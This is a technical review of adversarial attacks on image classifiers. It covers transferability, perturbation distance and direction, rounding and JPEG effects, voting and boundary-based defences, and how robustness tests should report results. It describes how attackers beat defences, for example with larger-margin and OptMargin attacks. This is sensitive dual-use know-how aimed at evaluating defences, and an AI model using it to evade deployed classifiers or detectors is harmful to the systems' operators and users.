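Here "error" means the attack's loss, so a low value is good for the attacker. The first term is small if the attack works on the source models everywhere within a distance ρ of the example. D measures how much the target models differ from the source models, and c₁ is a constant. Finding a flat region reduces the first term but does not change D, so a flat example can still fail on a target model that has learned something different.

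*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing attacks often settle in the wrong kind of flat region, a small patch of the loss surface surrounded by steep slopes. This can happen both to attacks that limit how much the loss rises within a radius ξ of the example and to those that limit ξ times the steepest gradient within that radius. The paper proposes an attack that combines the two measures and reports that it transfers better than six earlier attacks, including against a commercial image-recognition service.

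By those definitions, the steepest gradient is large if the gradient is large anywhere within the radius. A deceptive patch must therefore have its large gradients outside the radius or between the points that an attack samples. That makes it a problem of imperfect search, and the gains may come from searching more thoroughly.

Flatness is also hard to separate from distance. If the source misclassifies every image within a distance r of an example, that example is by definition at least r deep. Depth can also be estimated as the margin divided by the size of its gradient, so at a given margin, a smaller gradient implies a deeper example. In an untargeted attack, the cross-entropy past the boundary is about as steep as the margin, so an attack that searches for small cross-entropy gradients at a given margin also searches for deep examples.

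Paiton and colleagues independently found that the boundary between a photograph and its adversarial examples curved more than the boundary between two photographs of different classes, and that adversarial training flattened both. These trends held across architectures and random starts, so sharp curvature near adversarial examples seems to be a general property of ordinary networks. Transfer depends on whether two networks' boundaries curve in the same places, which is still unclear.

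### An experiment that would separate them

Most of these results fail to separate the effect of distance from that of direction. A larger budget lets an attack move further, but it also lets the attack move towards features that were previously out of reach. Changing the source model can also affect both distance and direction. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that robust classifiers are better sources than ordinary ones, and attributes this to the way small non-robust patterns are entangled with larger patterns that people can recognise. But a robust network's boundary is also farther from the input, so an attack has to make a larger change to fool it.

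The two-pixel classifiers show how distance and direction interact. The source has weights (3, 4) and the target (4, 3), and an attack can approach the source's boundary in several directions:

| Direction of the change | Distance to the source's boundary | Distance to the target's boundary | Overshoot needed to transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest way to the source's boundary | 0.600 | 0.646 | 7.6% |
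| Both pixels darkened equally | 0.606 | 0.626 | 3.3% |
| Shortest way to the target's boundary | 0.625 | 0.620 | None |

At an overshoot of 5%, the first change fails to transfer while the other two succeed, so the direction of the change affects the outcome. Distance does too, because raising the overshoot in the first direction from 5% to 10% makes the example transfer. A minimum-distortion attack uses the first direction because it requires the shortest change, although it is the worst of the three for transfer and shortens the change by at most 4%.

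An experiment on real networks could follow the same plan. For each image, researchers would collect perturbations from several attacks, such as a minimum-distortion attack, an L1 attack, Nakkiran's attack and one that follows an ensemble's gradients. They would use binary search to find where the source's label changes along each direction. To test direction, they would then place every example at the same overshoot, say 5%, and compare transfer rates. To test distance, they would keep each direction fixed and increase the overshoot until the target's label changes or the perturbation becomes visible.

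The result would be a curve of transfer rate against overshoot for each kind of direction. The curves should nearly coincide if distance explains the failures, and stay apart if direction does, with some remaining low however far the image moves. The researchers could also test sharpness by comparing flat and sharp examples with the same overshoot from the same attack. Measuring overshoot along a known line takes only a few dozen runs of the network, so these tests don't require the exact depth of an example.

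No study described so far has carried out both halves of this test on the same examples, though several have done part of it. Szegedy and colleagues varied the length and kept the direction fixed, but they tried only two lengths and did not measure overshoot. Tramèr and colleagues measured where a second boundary lies along a fixed line, but used only one adversarial direction per image. Nakkiran varied the direction under a fixed budget but did not control the overshoot.

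Katzir and Elovici's digits come closest to testing direction with distance held fixed, since all of their examples barely crossed the decision boundary. Examples made from the same digit transferred at similar rates, so direction might matter less than the choice of image when an example lies right at the boundary. But one attack produced all the examples, and if it kept finding nearly the same direction for each digit, the results give little evidence about other directions.

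## Consequences for detection and for robustness tests

An adversarial example just past the source model's decision boundary is fragile even on that model, because a slight change, sometimes just saving the image to a file, can move it back across the boundary.

### Rounding to whole grey levels

An 8-bit image can store only whole grey levels. If an attack raises a pixel from 120 to 120.4, rounding returns it to 120. An attack that changes every value by less than half a grey level leaves the saved image identical to the original.

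The fine-grid attack that Barni and colleagues used on forensic detectors usually shifts pixels by 0.255 grey levels, which rounding to whole levels would erase. The coarse version's shift of 2.55 rounds up to 3 and becomes slightly larger. They repeated their tests with rounded images and report, without giving figures, that rounding mainly weakened the attack on the source model and had little effect on transfer. The small effect on transfer makes sense, since the fine attack rarely transferred anyway.

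An attack can also concentrate its change in a few pixels, but the distortion limits how many values still differ after rounding. Each of these values must have moved by at least half a grey level, which adds at least 0.25 to the sum of squared changes. Their share is therefore at most the mean squared error divided by 0.25. At 72 dB, a typical PSNR for Li and colleagues' near-boundary examples, that is at most 1.6% of values.

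Carlini and Wagner explain that earlier work could largely ignore rounding because its changes to images were much larger than theirs. A gradient sign attack that shifts pixels by 10% of the brightness range nearly always still works after rounding. Their changes were small enough for rounding to matter, so they counted an attack as successful only if it worked on the rounded image. They repaired rounded images by adjusting one value at a time, and this never failed.

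Later methods account for rounding from the start. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) chooses whether to round each pixel up or down so that the image stays misclassified at low distortion, and *DMS* (2024) uses the gradient to make a similar choice. Zhang and colleagues measured the benefit with their boundary projection attack on Inception v3. With 100 steps, the average L2 distortion was 1.43 when the attack rounded only at the end, and 0.28 when it rounded at every step and adjusted the step lengths to compensate. Both versions succeeded every time.

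Rounding is thus a minor obstacle for an attacker who has the source model's gradients. But the attacker checks the repaired example only against the source model, so it can still be too close to the decision boundary to transfer.

### Recompression

JPEG compression also rounds, but it rounds the strengths of wave patterns within small blocks of the image, usually in much coarser steps. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) tested whether compression undoes attacks on OverFeat, a photograph classifier. The attacks used the one-step gradient sign method with changes of 1, 5 and 10 grey levels.

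With a perturbation of 1 grey level, the average probability of the network's original label fell from about 0.6 to below 0.15. Compressing the attacked images raised it to just over 0.4. With perturbations of 5 and 10 grey levels, compression made almost no difference.

They also took the changes that compression had made to each attacked image, shuffled them among the pixels, and added them to the attacked image instead. This noise was the same size as the effect of compression, but the original label's probability fell even further. Compression must therefore remove part of the attack's pattern. The one-step attack doesn't stop at the boundary either, so the experiment shows that small changes are easy to undo but doesn't directly test examples near the boundary.

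*Protecting JPEG Images Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) reports that accuracy on attacked images recovers as the rounding in compression becomes coarser, then drops once the rounding is too coarse.

### Taking a vote around the input

In *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, Cao and Gong (2017) based a defence on the fragility of near-boundary examples. Their classifier draws 1,000 random points from a small cube centred on the input, labels each one with the network, and returns the most common label. If the input is just inside the wrong class's region, most of the cube may still lie in the correct one.

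If the cube is too small, it stays within the wrong region, and if it is too large, it reaches other classes even around ordinary images. Cao and Gong enlarged it until accuracy on ordinary images began to fall, then went back one step. The resulting cube let each value change by up to 0.3 of the brightness range for handwritten digits and 0.02, or about 5 grey levels, for CIFAR-10. Accuracy on ordinary test images stayed at 99.4% for the digits and 90.1% for CIFAR-10.

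The vote has no usable gradient, so they computed the attacks on the ordinary network and tried the results on the vote. This makes the experiment a transfer test, with a target that is a smoothed version of the source. The table shows how often each targeted attack produced the label it wanted:

| Attack | Digits, single prediction | Digits, vote | CIFAR-10, single prediction | CIFAR-10, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
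| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 100% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L-infinity | 100% | 0.1% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Iterative gradient sign | 99.9% | 0.1% | 100% | 29% |
| One-step gradient sign | 38% | 11% | 72% | 50% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L0 | 100% | 19.1% | 100% | 6.3% |
| JSMA | 100% | 53% | 100% | 78% |

Attacks that fool the ordinary network with the smallest changes tend to do worst against the vote. On digits, JSMA changed an average of 72 pixels and Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack only 19, but JSMA succeeded against the vote almost three times as often. Cao and Gong suggest that larger changes leave an example farther from the boundary.

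The defence is weaker when the attacker accepts any wrong label. In that setting, Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack succeeded against the vote on 19% of digits and 16% of CIFAR-10 images, and the one-step gradient sign method succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image.

An attacker can also search for adversarial examples with a larger margin. With κ at about 20, Carlini and Wagner's targeted L2 attack beat the vote on every digit but needed 70% more distortion. Some of the altered digits had become hard for a person to recognise, so the true success rate on digits is lower. On CIFAR-10, the attack needed twice the distortion. Cao and Gong also tried extending each near-boundary change in a straight line. On digits, this succeeded at most 64% of the time, with changes twice as long. The larger-margin attack succeeded more often with less distortion, so it probably found better directions as well as going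 further.

### Examples with room on every side

He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, showed that beating the vote takes much less distortion than a large κ does. Their attack, OptMargin, extends Carlini and Wagner's objective to 20 copies of the image:

‖δ‖² + c · ( g(x + δ + v₁) + … + g(x + δ + v₂₀) )

Here g is an untargeted version of Carlini and Wagner's loss with κ = 0. Nineteen of the v's are random orthogonal shifts of equal length, and the last is zero. The network has to misclassify the image and all 19 shifted copies, even if only barely. An image that meets this condition is some distance from the decision boundary in many directions.

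He and colleagues tested 100 images from each dataset. Changes are root-mean-square averages in grey levels.

| Attack | Change, digits | Vote's accuracy, digits | Change, CIFAR-10 | Vote's accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99% | – | 93% |
| Carlini and Wagner, κ = 0 | 19 | 95% | 0.8 | 71% |
| OptMargin | 40 | 1% | 1.1 | 5% |
| One-step gradient sign | 56 | 16% | 8.0 | 16% |

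On CIFAR-10, OptMargin's changes were only 37% longer than those of the near-boundary attack. Carlini and Wagner's attack with κ = 40 needed changes of 2.9 grey levels. OptMargin and the near-boundary attack both use κ = 0, so readers could not tell them apart if a paper reported only the value of κ.

The researchers then measured how far each image was from the boundary in many random directions, and which class lay on the other side. For digits they used 784 directions at right angles to one another, plus their opposites. Around near-boundary examples, a small step in nearly every direction led back to the original class. If the boundary were flat, only one direction in each opposite pair would reach it, and a vote would be close to a tie. The boundary must bend around these examples, leaving them in a narrow part of the wrong class's region. This explains why the vote works so well, even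 though random noise hardly moves an image towards a flat boundary.

OptMargin's examples were farther from the decision boundary, but still closer than ordinary images. On digit images, no single distance threshold separated the two groups. He et al. therefore trained a small neural network on the full list of distances and on how often the same few classes appeared across the boundary. With the standard digit classifier, the network was 90.4% accurate on whichever group it classified worse, ordinary or attacked images. The best result on CIFAR-10 was 96.4%, with an adversarially trained classifier.

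The detector's accuracy depended on the attack used to train it. When He and colleagues trained it on near-boundary digits, it missed only 1% of other near-boundary examples but 74.1% of OptMargin's. On a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, it missed 56.8% of OptMargin's examples. Gradient sign examples, which had much larger distortion, were harder to detect even when the detector was trained on them. On CIFAR-10, it missed 32.9% of them and raised false alarms on 20% of ordinary images. It took up to 70 seconds to measure the boundaries around one image. He and colleagues left open whether an attacker could imitate the surroundings of an ordinary image more closely.

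### Boundary-based detectors in 2026

The detector A²D attacks each incoming image and measures how much change it takes to flip the label. An image that is already adversarial usually needs less change than a clean one, because it lies close to the decision boundary.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, give the idea a guarantee. Let L be a Lipschitz constant, here for the whole list of logits rather than a single margin. Over a distance r, the difference between two logits changes by at most √2 × L × r. If the right class originally led by q and the wrong class ends with a margin of m, the difference has changed by q + m. For an attack with an L2 budget of ε,

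m ≤ √2 · L · ε − q

The detector doesn't have the value of q, but q cannot be negative. The detector can therefore catch every successful attack within the budget by rejecting all inputs with a margin below √2 · L · ε. With L = 1 and ε = 0.3, the threshold is 0.42.

The detector raises false alarms because ordinary images can have small margins too. On a CIFAR-10 network built to have L = 1, the detector rejected 31.5% of ordinary images at a budget of 0.3 and 95% at a budget of 1.

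For standard networks, the usable values of L are too large to help, so the researchers estimate L separately around each input. The guarantee then covers only some of the attacked images. On a CIFAR-10 VGG16, both versions of this detector caught every example within the budget, but they also rejected about 30% of ordinary images at a budget of 0.1 and 93% at 0.5. Carlini and Wagner's untargeted attack needed an average change of 0.11 on Cao and Gong's CIFAR-10 network. If the VGG16 is similar, the average minimum-distortion example exceeds a budget of 0.1.

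The results look better on ViT-B/16, an image transformer for large photographs. At a budget of 0.1, the better version caught all the attacks with 3.6% false alarms, while A²D caught 89.5% with 11.2%. But an L2 change of 0.1, spread over about 150,000 values, is 0.07 grey levels per value. Rounding the image would erase at least 98% of the individual changes before the image reached a detector. At a budget of 1, the new detector caught 99.3% of the attacks with 26.6% false alarms, while A²D caught 93.1% with 11.2%.

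Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the detector and seeks the largest possible wrong-class margin. At most 2.8% of these attacks on large photographs got past both the network and the detector, and none did on CIFAR-10. But the attacker had to keep each change within the declared budget, and the researchers make no claims about larger changes. A larger change can reach a larger margin, which is also how attackers beat the vote.

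Other kinds of detector have done worse against attackers who know about them. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) examines detectors that measure how unusual an image's internal features are. Unlike most attacks, the one it uses changes an image a great deal but leaves the network's label the same. When the attack also kept the features close to normal, detection fell to 0%, even for a detector fitted on separate data.

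Not all tests include such informed attacks yet. *GraphRectify* (2026), which adapts detectors from one network to another, includes them in its final evaluation. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) draws its CIFAR examples from four older attacks, including DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, which by default stop at the boundary. Given the 74.1% miss rate reported by He and colleagues, success on examples near the boundary may not extend to examples farther past it.

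### What a transfer test should report

A defender whose network resists minimum-distortion examples needs to know how much farther an attack would have to go to succeed, which a single transfer rate doesn't show. In Li and colleagues' test on median-filter detectors, requiring a larger margin raised one attack's transfer rate from 8.4% to 91.2%. The target was the same in both cases, so the 8.4% rate reflected when the attack stopped at least as much as how secure the target was.

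A sound test includes a plot of transfer rate against distortion, and preferably another against the source model's logit margin, because neither distortion nor margin alone predicts transfer.

Zhang and colleagues draw a similar curve for attacks on a single network. They run a fixed-budget attack at several budgets and record the smallest one that works for each image. A transfer test shouldn't copy this step, because an attacker who can't query the target doesn't know which budget worked. Suppose budgets of 4 and 8 grey levels each fool the target on half the images, with no overlap between the halves. Choosing the better budget for each image afterwards gives a transfer rate of 100%, but an attacker who has to pick one budget for all images would get 50%.

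Robustness tests need to report the attack's stopping rule as well as its name, including the required margin, the step size, the number of steps and the spacing of any search over strengths. Barni and colleagues are a good model. For each of their two search increments, they list the PSNR, the average and largest pixel changes, and the success rate on both networks. Their median-filter detectors would have looked easy to fool through transfer if they had reported only the coarse increment, and nearly immune if they had reported only the fine one.

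The attack code can also change the result. He et al. note that Carlini and Wagner's own code returns nothing if it cannot reach the required margin, even if it found a weaker adversarial example. With κ = 40, it succeeded on only 28% of images against an adversarially trained digit network. If 90% of those examples then fooled a target, the transfer rate would be 90% of the successful examples but only 25% of all the images. Researchers need to state which rate they are reporting. They should also state whether they rounded the images, and test the same saved files on both networks.

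A transfer test needs more than one source model, because adversarial examples can transfer often from one detector to another but almost never in the other direction. The test should use several sources with different designs and training data, and report results for each source-target pair as well as the average, because a real attacker can choose the best source or combine several.

Two controls make the results much easier to interpret. Testing the target on inputs with random noise of the same size shows how many of its errors come from distortion alone. Testing the adversarial examples on a retrained, undefended copy of the source shows how many would fail to transfer even without a defence. If only 4% transfer to that copy, as with the near-boundary attack in *TREND*, a 4% transfer rate on a defended target is no evidence that the defence works.

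A low transfer success rate at every distortion shows robustness only against attackers who cannot query the target model. The ballot classifier CaiT, for example, resisted transferred examples but not an attack that queried it.
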